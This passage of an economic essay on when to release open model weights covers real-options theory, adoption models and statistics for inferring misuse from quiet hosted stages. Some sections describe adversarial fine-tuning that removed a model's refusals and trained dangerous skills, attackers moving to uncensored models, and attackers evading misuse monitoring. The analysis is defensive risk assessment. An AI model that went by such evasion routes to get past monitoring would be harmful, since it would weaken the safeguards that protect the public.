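Suppose the benefits are worth exactly $1 billion today, so building at once would gain nothing. With a trigger of $2 billion, the right to build is worth (2 − 1) × (1 ÷ 2)² = $0.25 billion. Triggers of $1.5 billion and $3 billion are both worse, at about $0.22 billion, because the first yields too small a gain and the second is too remote. Even with the best trigger, half of all such canals would never be built, because at these rates the benefits have only an even chance of ever reaching $2 billion.

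The required ratio rises with volatility, because someone who hasn't built yet avoids the loss if benefits fall sharply and can still build if they rise. It falls quickly if the project is losing value. With a discount rate of 2% and a volatility of about 14%, McDonald and Siegel find a required ratio of 2 when benefits hold steady on average, 1.20 when they shrink by 5% a year, and 1.04 when they shrink by 25% a year.

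### Applying the rule to model weights

For a release of weights, V would be the expected benefits and F the expected harm. The payout rate would be what people lose each year by going without the weights, including the value the model loses as better ones overtake it. Both V and F can change while the developer waits. McDonald and Siegel allow for this and show that the builder should then act when V ÷ F reaches a trigger value. The volatility would be the rate at which new evidence moves that ratio.

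Nobody can measure this volatility with any confidence. The volatility of a company's shares can be estimated from past prices, but there is no market in the expected harm from an AI model. Suppose the discount rate is 4% and the benefits of a release fade at 50% a year, which may be about right for such a fast-moving field. If volatility is 20%, the required ratio is 1.04, so the developer should publish as soon as the benefits slightly exceed the harm. If volatility is 100%, the required ratio is 1.96. The formula is therefore of little use to a developer who can't tell which volatility is closer to the truth.

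Evidence about models also tends to arrive in large jumps. In the running example, the expected benefits are 90 points and the expected harm is 40, a ratio of 2.25, so under the rule of 2 the developer should publish. But an alarm from the hosted stage would cut the ratio to 0.23, and a quiet stage would raise it to 4.3. The formula ignores the chance of such a jump because it assumes small steps. With this stage available at a 10% delay loss, the developer should publish immediately only if the ratio is above 3.8, which corresponds to the 6.2% probability of danger found earlier. Expected benefits still have to exceed expected harm by a margin, but the size of that margin has to come from the stage's error rates and the delay loss, not from the factor of 2 used for canal-building.

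McDonald and Siegel's basic case also assumes that the opportunity lasts forever, but a rival's release could end it. This risk works like a higher discount rate and lowers the required ratio.

The more recent *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies real-options mathematics directly to AI companies, to try to explain why they alternate long quiet spells with bursts of small updates and the occasional overhaul. In the model, a firm can make a cheap, reversible "patch" or an expensive "pivot" that is harder to undo, and it controls how often it publishes results on performance and safety. Buhai measures irreversibility by what it would cost to switch course after a takeover of the firm. The model doesn't cover the fact that nobody can recall copies of released weights, so it can't be used to decide when to publish them. Buhai also predicts that firms will disclose less just before a major release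 to manage their reputations. If so, a company's silence before a release is not a reliable sign that it is busy testing.

### Choices that are a matter of degree

Publishing a finished model's weights is an all-or-nothing act, and the irreversibility effect is well established for such acts. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves it for evidence that is only partly reliable, using Blackwell's definition of a more informative experiment. Better evidence makes waiting more valuable but doesn't help someone who has already committed. So a developer that would wait for the results of one stage would also wait for those of a more informative stage that took no longer.

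Many other choices are a matter of degree, and Epstein's results for these are mixed. In one of his examples, a planner can pave any part of a stretch of farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it is best to pave now. In another, a person divides their wealth between spending now and saving, and will get some news about investment returns before deciding how much to save next. Expecting better information is a reason to save more now, to have more money to invest when it arrives, but also a reason to save less, since a person who will be able to invest wisely can worry less about the future. Which effect is larger depends on the person's aversion to risk. In a third example, a firm orders machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning more. Expecting better information can lead it to order more machinery or less, depending partly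 on how easily workers can replace machines.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found something similar for a product whose use may cause damage later. The prospect that science will soon reveal how bad the damage is justifies cutting back now only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means how strongly uncertainty about the future makes someone set resources aside.

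*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, though it fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

Expecting to know more soon is a sound reason not to publish the full weights today, provided the losses from delay are small enough. It does not automatically justify caution in choices of degree, such as how many people to admit to hosted access or how capable a smaller model to publish first. If the developer can watch the results of hosted access and cut it back, expecting good evidence may be a reason to start with 10,000 users rather than 1,000.

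### When the delay is irreversible too

Withholding also has permanent effects. Climate economists have studied a similar problem, since both polluting and preventing pollution can involve commitments that are hard to undo. According to *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996), a society that expects to learn more about climate change has a reason to emit less now, because it may be unable to reverse the damage. It also has a reason to spend less now on emission-control equipment, because it can't get the money back if the danger turns out to be small. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't determine which way to err. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a related study of greenhouse gases, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. The nearest equivalent for a developer would be to withhold weights for three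 months and then reconsider, rather than promise never to publish them.

The benefits lost while a developer waits often can't be recovered. A hospital that needed a private model in March can't use one released in June to treat its March patients. But the developer still has the same choices in June as it had in March. The calculation already includes the lost benefits in the delay loss, and they don't create an option value for releasing early that would offset the option value of waiting.

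A delay can also close off choices. While the weights are held back, hospitals might sign long contracts with the provider of a closed model, or programmers might build their tools around a competitor and never switch. A later release would then be permanently less valuable. Suppose a stage in the running example removed 20% of the benefits in this way and left the damage from a dangerous release unchanged. That exceeds the 18.1% limit for a loss of this kind, so the developer should publish now, even though it can never take the weights back.

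## Whether time or use produces the evidence

Waiting to learn helps only if evidence arrives during the wait, and some evidence about an AI model may come only from use. If the evidence in the running example comes from watching users, a developer that waits the same period without letting anyone use the model learns nothing and gets 45 points, less than the 50 it would get by publishing immediately. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite recommendations, largely because they rest on different assumptions about where evidence comes from.

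### Evidence that arrives with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

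Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if so. As long as nothing happens, Bayes' rule lowers μ:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

So the odds of a disaster shrink by the same proportion with every year that passes without one. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 5% a year, so a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without one, μ is 8.4%, and after 40 such years it is 3.3%. The equation does not include the number of sectors using the technology.

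Now let Q_O and Q_N be what a sector produces with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N the rates at which these grow, ρ the discount rate, η the chance that the sector can't switch back, and k the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of Q_N. In the version they use for their numerical illustration, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (k − 1) × Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

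The left side is the sector's yearly gain from switching. The right side is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, multiplied by all the present and future losses that would follow. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and Q_N's lead grows, so the sectors switch one by one, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

Surprisingly, faster growth in the new technology can justify adopting it later. Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4%, old-technology growth of 2%, an even chance of being trapped, and damages of one to five times output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, the last sectors should switch after about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, they should wait almost 60. By the same formula, a sector with damages of twice its output should switch after about 29 years in the slower case and 37 in the faster one. A better technology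 does more damage when people misuse it, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses little of them. In sectors where damages would be small relative to output, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

This argument for patience doesn't apply to a single set of weights, because the files don't improve after the developer finishes them and their value falls as better models appear. The growth result may bear on how quickly society should come to rely on open models in general, but a developer deciding about one model has no large, far-off benefits to protect by waiting.

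The belief equation is more useful because it quantifies Bernanke's point that news has to arrive soon to justify waiting. With λ at 5% a year, three months without harm lower a 20% estimate of danger only to 19.8%. If the harm would appear after a month on average, the same three months lower the estimate to 1.2%.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption. They also concede that early adoption may help society learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a response to the working paper on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, lists such learning among the reasons for going faster.

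### Evidence that comes from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models the case where use produces the evidence. In the first of two periods, a planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x. The planner therefore learns nothing if there is no adoption, and learns for certain whether the technology is harmful if adoption is full.

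Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and also damage d if the technology is harmful. The discount factor δ is the first-period value of one point in the second period. In this example, b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who has no chance of learning more should adopt if the probability of harm μ is below b ÷ d, or 25%.

If the planner can undo adoption, adopting fully in the first period is worth

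b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The last term is the second period, when the planner carries on only if the technology has proved harmless. The total is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb) = 1.9 ÷ 4.9 = 39%

At a 30% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.2 points in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. The chance to learn makes the technology worth adopting when it otherwise would not be. In his manuscript for an April 2024 conference, Gans writes the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the limit to 61%. That looks like a slip, because his payoff expression already gives a loss of 0.55 points at a 50% chance of harm.

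If the planner can't undo adoption, full adoption in the first period is best only when

μ ≤ b ÷ ((1 + δ)d − δb) = 1 ÷ 6.7 = 15%

Above 15%, the planner should adopt partially and expand if no harm appears. At a 20% chance of harm, the best starting level is about 69%. Partial adoption stops being worthwhile at about 29%. (The manuscript's formula gives 33%, but between those figures the planner does better by not adopting at all.)

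When adoption is reversible, learning from use always favours speed. When it is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious but can lead a pessimist, who would otherwise adopt nothing, to adopt a little. Gans calls evidence that doesn't require adoption "lab learning", and in his model it never gives the planner a reason to speed up.

### The same choice for model weights

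A developer can't publish 69% of a release in Gans's sense, because once a few people have the weights, they can give them to everyone else. Suppose a developer faces Gans's payoffs and a 20% chance of harm, and any evidence that arrives by the second period is conclusive. Suppose also, for now, that hosted access brings the same benefits and damage as open weights.

| Course of action | First period | Second period | Total |
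|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Keep the model private, if only use reveals harm | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Keep the model private, if time reveals harm | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Offer hosted access, if hosted use reveals harm | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Publishing teaches the developer as much as any other option, but the developer can't act on what it learns. With the same prior and payoffs, keeping the model private is much better than publishing if time reveals the harm, and much worse if only use reveals it.

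Hosted access does best because it is reversible, which is worth 0.54 points here. In a separate commentary, Gans (2024) urges governments and companies to look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

Real hosted access is less attractive than this because it usually delivers fewer benefits than open weights and may not reveal the relevant harm. If it brought half the benefits and half the damage, it would beat immediate publication only if it exposed more than about 19% of harmful models. It might expose fewer than that if the main danger comes from people removing the safeguards, which they can't do while the developer controls the model.

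For a single developer, waiting also brings evidence from use, because other companies publish comparable models in the meantime and people use them. Gans notes that countries can learn from one another's AI adoption in this way, but that such spillovers tend to leave everyone with too little learning. If every developer waited for someone else's release to reveal the dangers, they would all learn very little.

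### Attacking one's own model before release

A developer can also look for evidence without giving anyone access. On 11 July 2025, a week before OpenAI planned to publish its open-weight model gpt-oss, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release for more safety tests. Gizmodo quotes him explaining that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published the model the following month.

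*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release its weights. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it in biology, giving it a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions.

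The biology training worked to some extent. The altered model scored much higher on several tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer, but it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and about the same as o3 on average across four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

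The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

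According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a risk threshold the company set, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. An internal safety group concluded that the model stayed below the threshold in both fields even after hostile training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. That comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give the other models the same training.

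These results gave OpenAI decent grounds for publishing without exposing anyone to the model first. But outsiders can't tell what result, if any, would have stopped the release. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and asked OpenAI for clear criteria defining "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. The criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests but was still officially below "High".

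METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI considered only those it could carry out within 14 business days, so the time available limited how much it could learn. It also excluded attackers with more resources than it had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on.

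Thinking Machines has since used similar tests on its Inkling models. In 2026, it trained versions to comply with harmful requests but, unlike OpenAI, doesn't describe training them in dangerous skills. It published the larger model's weights on 15 July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights of Inkling-Small would follow "after testing". Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

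Pre-release testing can change what a developer does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that the company suspected might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Further evaluations persuaded OpenAI that Astra had reached that level, and the company required stronger safeguards. OpenAI could impose these because it hosts the model. If Astra's weights had been open, users could have removed the safeguards.

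A developer that skips such tests may learn the same facts too late to use them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on an outside evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading hosted models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and it refused none of the risky tasks it was given. Any developer can run such an evaluation without public use, while it can still withhold the weights.

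### What laboratory tests leave out

A laboratory test shows what a model can do with the tools the testers have. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools, and they cite studies in which dividing a task among several AI agents improved performance. Their training data also contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. People can combine the same published weights with better tools a year later. The developer can repeat its tests then, but it can no longer withhold the model.

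The tests also substitute for attacks that nobody can responsibly carry out. OpenAI's simulated networks were simpler than a real company's, so a model that failed to break into them was unlikely to break into a real one. A success would have been much harder to interpret. As open models improve and begin to pass such tests, the results will be reassuring less often, and developers will need more evidence from other sources.

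Some harms depend on how people respond to a model. Gans argues that laboratory evidence transfers well when the process stays the same outside the laboratory, as it often does for drugs and building materials, but less well when people adapt. In schools, for example, generative AI may at first make assessment harder and demotivate students, but provide personal tutoring in the longer term. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

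That is a good argument for letting people use AI, but a weaker one for publishing weights. Students and employers probably respond to a hosted chatbot in much the same way as to one running on their own computers, so a developer can observe most of these effects through hosted access, which it can still withdraw. It can't learn from laboratory tests or a hosted service how many people will seek out an unmonitored copy to do harm, or how persistent they will be. It can learn about that from comparable models that others have already published. If there are none, the developer will have to decide without knowing, because extending the hosted stage won't provide the answer.

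## What it means when no misuse is seen

A stage may well end without any sign of serious misuse. In 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model after finding no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. How much this should reassure a developer depends on how likely the developer was to see nothing even if the model were dangerous.

### The rule of three

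Medical researchers have a standard way of interpreting a study in which no harm was seen. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make organs show up on scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors had used the new one on 167 patients and seen no reactions.

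Suppose each patient has the same chance p of reacting. The chance that one patient doesn't react is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n patients react is (1 − p)^n. The highest risk that still fits the results reasonably well is the one at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

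p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its risk is about 3 in n. For the new contrast agent, that bound is 3 ÷ 167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one.

The rule is closely related to statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, doctors would have only a 22% chance of seeing at least one reaction among 167 patients, and they would need about 2,000 patients to raise that chance to 95%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series.

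Suppose 10,000 people use a hosted model and none of them misuse it. The upper bound on the misuse rate is then 3 in 10,000. Even a rate that low would mean 900 people misusing the weights if three million later downloaded them.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent, the risk is the same in each, and somebody would notice every event. Applying the result to later users also assumes that they resemble the earlier ones. AI data often don't meet these conditions. A million requests from a thousand people are much closer to a thousand trials than to a million, because most of the people who would misuse a model may be absent from the thousand. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds a similar problem in the zero and near-zero results that AI companies report from their own tests. One OpenAI figure comes from repeated attempts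 at a single task, while an Anthropic figure counts tasks with 30 attempts at each, so neither number can simply be used as n. Some companies report 0% without saying how many trials they ran or how they rounded, so readers can't calculate a bound.

The upper bound can also be much higher than the estimated risk. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) return to the contrast agent and start by assuming it is probably about as risky as the old one. After 167 patients without a reaction, they estimate the risk at 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%, far below 1.8%.

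Treating the bound as an estimate can do harm. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If one cautiously sets the test's false positive rate at the rule of three's upper bound, the chance that she had the disorder is below 2%, but with the best estimate of that rate, it is about 5%. Similarly, a developer whose monitoring has never raised a false alarm will take a real alarm less seriously than it should if it assumes the highest false alarm rate that its record allows.

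### Incidents that nobody notices

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any study that found no adverse effects how thorough its detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. If a developer notices each incident with probability q, the upper bound rises from 3 ÷ n to 3 ÷ (n × q). If q is 10%, detecting no misuse among 10,000 users is compatible with 30 of them having misused the model. At that rate, 9,000 people would misuse a model downloaded by three million.

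For the release decision, the developer needs to know how far a quiet stage should lower its estimate that the model is dangerous. Let m be the number of incidents it would expect to notice during the stage if the model were dangerous:

m = users × incidents per user per month × months × chance of noticing each

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of noticing none is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. (The rule of three is the case where m is 3, since e^(−3) is 5%.) Suppose also that a harmless model would cause no incidents of this kind. Bayes' rule then gives

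odds of danger after a quiet stage = prior odds × e^(−m)

Suppose a dangerous model would cause two serious incidents on average during a stage, and the developer would notice each with probability 0.1. Then m is 0.2, and the chance of seeing nothing is 0.82. If the developer in the running example starts with a 10% probability of danger and sees nothing, the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.091, and the probability falls only to 8.3%. Lowering the probability to 5% would require an m of ln(0.111 ÷ 0.0526), or about 0.75, and lowering it to 1% would require about 2.4.

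The factors in m multiply, so a developer can make up for a shortfall in one by increasing another. Suppose the stage above lasts three months, with 10,000 users and 10% detection. The table changes one of these values at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Probability of danger after a quiet stage | Expected detected incidents (m) | Months needed | Or users needed | Or detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
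| 8.3% | 0.2 | 3 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 11 | 37,000 | 37% |
| 1% | 2.4 | 36 | 120,000 | impossible |

Raising the detection rate from 10% to 37% provides as much evidence as waiting eight more months. But with 10,000 users, even perfect monitoring can't bring the estimate down to 1% in three months, because two expected incidents are too few. The developer could reach 1% in three months with 40,000 users and a 30% detection rate.

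More users also mean more harm during the stage if the model is dangerous, and they add evidence only if some of them might misuse it. Admitting another 30,000 hospital staff, for example, would raise the user count but barely change m.

The returns diminish quickly as m rises. If the developer withholds the weights after any detected incident, the stage is worth 40 × (1 − e^(−m)) points before subtracting the loss from delay. That is 7 points when m is 0.2, 21 when it is 0.75 and 36 when it is 2.4, out of a possible 40. The original hosted stage, which catches half of all dangerous models, corresponds to an m of about 0.7.

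A reviewer who sees one odd conversation might not recognise it as a new kind of problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) therefore assumes, in an audit of misbehaviour by AI models, that reviewers will reliably identify a new type of misbehaviour only if it appears at least ten times in the sample. On that assumption, the 95% bound for a single type is about 16 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n. The bound would have to be about 20 ÷ n to give the same confidence that none of ten types had been missed.

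### Why a quiet stage can mislead

The value of m depends on guesses about how misuse happens, and several common mistakes make it too high.

Misuse can start some time after people get access, because attackers need time to discover what a model can do and to build tools around it. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used its Claude models to carry out cyberattacks largely autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the method had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. If misuse began only in the third month of the three-month stage, m would fall from 0.2 to 0.07, and a stage with no observed misuse would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 9.4%. A fourth month would then add as much evidence as the first three.

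Capable attackers may also wait on purpose. If a developer announces that it will publish the weights in three months unless it sees misuse, anyone planning an attack has a good reason to hold off, because they avoid exposure and later get a copy that nobody can monitor. Attackers may also wait when a developer publishes a smaller model first, since an attacker who needs the stronger model gains little from the weaker one.

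Such restraint is hard to tell from safety. Anthropic's threat report covers activity that the company found through its own monitoring and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one involved its more capable Fable or Mythos models. That was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. In cybersecurity, Anthropic points to the strong safeguards on Fable and Mythos, which may well be the explanation. But the result would look the same if attackers were avoiding the most closely guarded models, or if the less capable ones were good enough for them.

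If the stage consists of publishing a smaller model, the developer has no logs to check. Malicious activity is moving towards open-weight models, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), which draws on consultations with AI companies, security firms and researchers. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini and colleagues (2026) at Cisco's security group Talos describe one attacker making a switch of this kind, which they found in prompt logs that coding tools such as Claude Code had left on attackers' machines. When a model with safeguards got in the way, the attacker moved to an uncensored version, which completed the task. To the first model's provider, the attacker would have seemed to give up.

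Even when an attack comes to light, investigators may be unable to connect it to a model. In May 2026 the security company Sophos, which has data from more than 625,000 customer organisations, found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to write and test malware inside a customer's network. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), its analysts could establish the role of AI because the attacker had left the development files on a device they could examine. In many other incidents, AI assistance leaves no trace in the data that security companies collect, so Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any such company can prove.

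The Paris Peace Forum explains why combining sources is difficult. An AI company can see what an attacker asked its model to do, but often can't see whether the attack worked. A company protecting the victim's computers sees the damage but not the requests. There is no agreed standard for flagging an incident as AI-related, so the two may never match their records. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, which reviews six sources of evidence, notes that attackers can make this harder by dividing an attack among several providers' models.

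The losses at each step multiply. The same review cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. Suppose investigators checked half of the reported cases for AI use and traced one in five of those to a particular model. The last two figures are invented, but they don't seem too pessimistic. The developer would then learn of 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1.5%, of incidents. With two expected incidents, a stage with no observed misuse would lower a 10% estimate only to 9.7%.

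The hardest danger to rule out is a rare catastrophe with no smaller attacks beforehand. If a dangerous model would enable one large attack every five years on average, three months without an attack would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.6%, even with perfect detection. The absence of smaller incidents would be more informative if they would come from the same people and abilities as the large attack. For example, if there were a hundred failed attempts for every successful attack, seeing none during a stage of the release would be much stronger evidence of safety. But the absence of phishing complaints is little evidence about whether someone could use the model to make a pathogen.

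*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers whether governments could relax limits on AI development after a period without incidents. It concludes that such a period would be weak evidence, mainly because safety under the limits doesn't establish safety without them. Similarly, a lack of misuse under hosted access doesn't establish that open weights would be safe. The paper adds that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. A competitor could do the same during a stage, so a developer should investigate who caused an incident before treating it as a warning.

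### Estimating the detection rate

None of these sources can show what share of AI misuse gets noticed, because nobody knows how many cases were missed. Published counts of incidents are a poor substitute. The AI Risk Repository, a project that tracks AI incidents, counted 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that raw counts like these mix together how often people report harm, how widely they use AI and how often that use causes harm. A count could fall because AI had become safer or because journalists had lost interest in reporting incidents.

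According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an incident index for insurers, public incident databases and companies' own figures are both biased. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and news coverage, so it probably misses more incidents as AI becomes routine. A company's own figures rise when it spends more on detection. A company that bans few accounts may have well-behaved users or weak monitoring, so a low ban count alone shouldn't reassure anyone.

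Drug regulators have long faced the same difficulty. People who take an approved drug can report side effects, but nobody knows how many fail to do so. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance that companies should not estimate the frequency of a side effect from these voluntary reports. Under this guidance, if the side effect never appeared in the trials, companies should apply the rule of three to the number of trial patients instead. The result may overestimate the frequency, but it is based on a known number of patients who were monitored.

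A developer running hosted access can plant test cases, which drug companies can't do. It could hire people to make, say, 20 realistic attempts to misuse the model without warning the monitoring team, then count how many the team catches. If the team caught none, the developer could be 95% confident that the detection rate was no higher than 14%. If the team caught two, the best estimate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. For the three-month stage, that range puts m between 0.02 and 0.6. Twenty attempts are therefore enough to reveal very poor monitoring, but too few to establish how informative a stage with no detected misuse would be.

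Outside investigations offer a second check on how much misuse a provider detects. If researchers like those at Talos recovered logs from 50 attackers' machines, and the provider had already flagged 10 of the accounts, that would suggest a detection rate of 20%. The true rate is probably lower, because attackers careless enough to leave logs behind are probably also easier for the provider to catch.

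### When silence is strong enough to matter

Seeing no misuse is still evidence, because any chance of noticing an incident makes a quiet stage at least slightly reassuring. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents have answered truthfully, burglary must be rare, but if only 10% have answered, it may not be. A quiet stage matters for a release only if it is strong enough evidence to change the decision.

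For a developer who starts at 10% and was going to publish anyway, it never is. For a developer inclined to withhold, it is strong enough only if

m > ln(prior odds ÷ threshold odds)

With the 20% decision threshold, a developer who starts at 30% needs an m of at least 0.54, and one who starts at 50% needs at least 1.39. The stage with two expected incidents and 10% detection has an m of only 0.2, so seeing no misuse during it would justify a release only for a developer who starts between 20% and 23%. With an m of 2.4, seeing no misuse would be enough for any developer who starts below 73%.

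If enough people use a model, the absence of reported misuse is informative even when most misuse goes undetected. Suppose another company has published a comparable model, and three million people have used it for a year. At the rate assumed earlier, a dangerous model would have caused about 2,400 serious incidents. Even if only 1.5% of these came to light and could be traced to the model, that would be 36. Hearing of none would be overwhelming evidence against a danger of that kind, and much better evidence than a small, closely watched release stage could provide. It would be only weak evidence against a catastrophe expected once in five years.

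More time and more users don't help if the relevant misuse is invisible. Suppose there is an even chance that the people who would make the model dangerous are all waiting for the weights. Half of all dangerous models would then show no misuse, however long the hosted stage lasted. A developer that initially puts the chance of danger at 10% could never get below 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3%, by watching hosted use. One that starts at 40% could never get below 25%, which is above the threshold, so no amount of hosted use without visible misuse should persuade it to publish. It would need evidence that doesn't depend on attackers using the hosted model, such as the results of trying to make the model dangerous in its own laboratory.

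## What delay costs and when another stage repays it

A developer that isn't convinced by one quiet stage can run another. But every stage adds some loss from delay, and each quiet stage makes the next one less likely to find danger. The running example mostly uses a delay loss of 10% for illustration, though the actual loss depends on how long the stage lasts and what happens to the benefits of the release in the meantime.

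### Benefits that arrive late and benefits that never arrive

Some benefits are only postponed. A museum that plans to catalogue its archive with a private model loses little by starting in June instead of March. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a three-month wait reduces the value of such a benefit by 2.4%. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* assumes a rate of 35%, at which the same wait reduces it by about 8%.

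Other benefits are lost permanently. A company that pays for a closed model from March to June doesn't get its money back when a cheaper open model appears. According to MIT Sloan, the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models achieve about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to run. They estimated that moving demand to open models where it made sense would save users about $25 billion a year, or roughly $6 billion every three months.

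That is far more than any one delayed release would cost, because people can already get most of the saving from existing open models. A new model adds only its advantage over those. Many customers also wouldn't switch quickly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the prices behind the estimate, taken from the marketplace OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens (word-like pieces of text) and open ones $0.23, yet closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens, even though switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter. Elsewhere, users would also have to leave behind their chat histories and any personalisation built on them.

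The benefit lost to a delay depends largely on how soon better models replace the delayed one. If nothing ever replaced it, a three-month delay would postpone all its benefits by three months. If a better model will make it obsolete next March regardless of the delay, users lose three months of use, probably the most valuable three.

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers to measure how long they stay in use. She counted a paper only if its researchers had used the model to produce a result. Use of a typical model rises, peaks and then declines. Models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years, and those released in 2023 peaked after 1.5. Each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to the peak and a 23% shorter lifespan, defined as the time use stays above half its peak. If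 the time to the peak kept shrinking at that rate, models released in 2026 would peak after about seven months.

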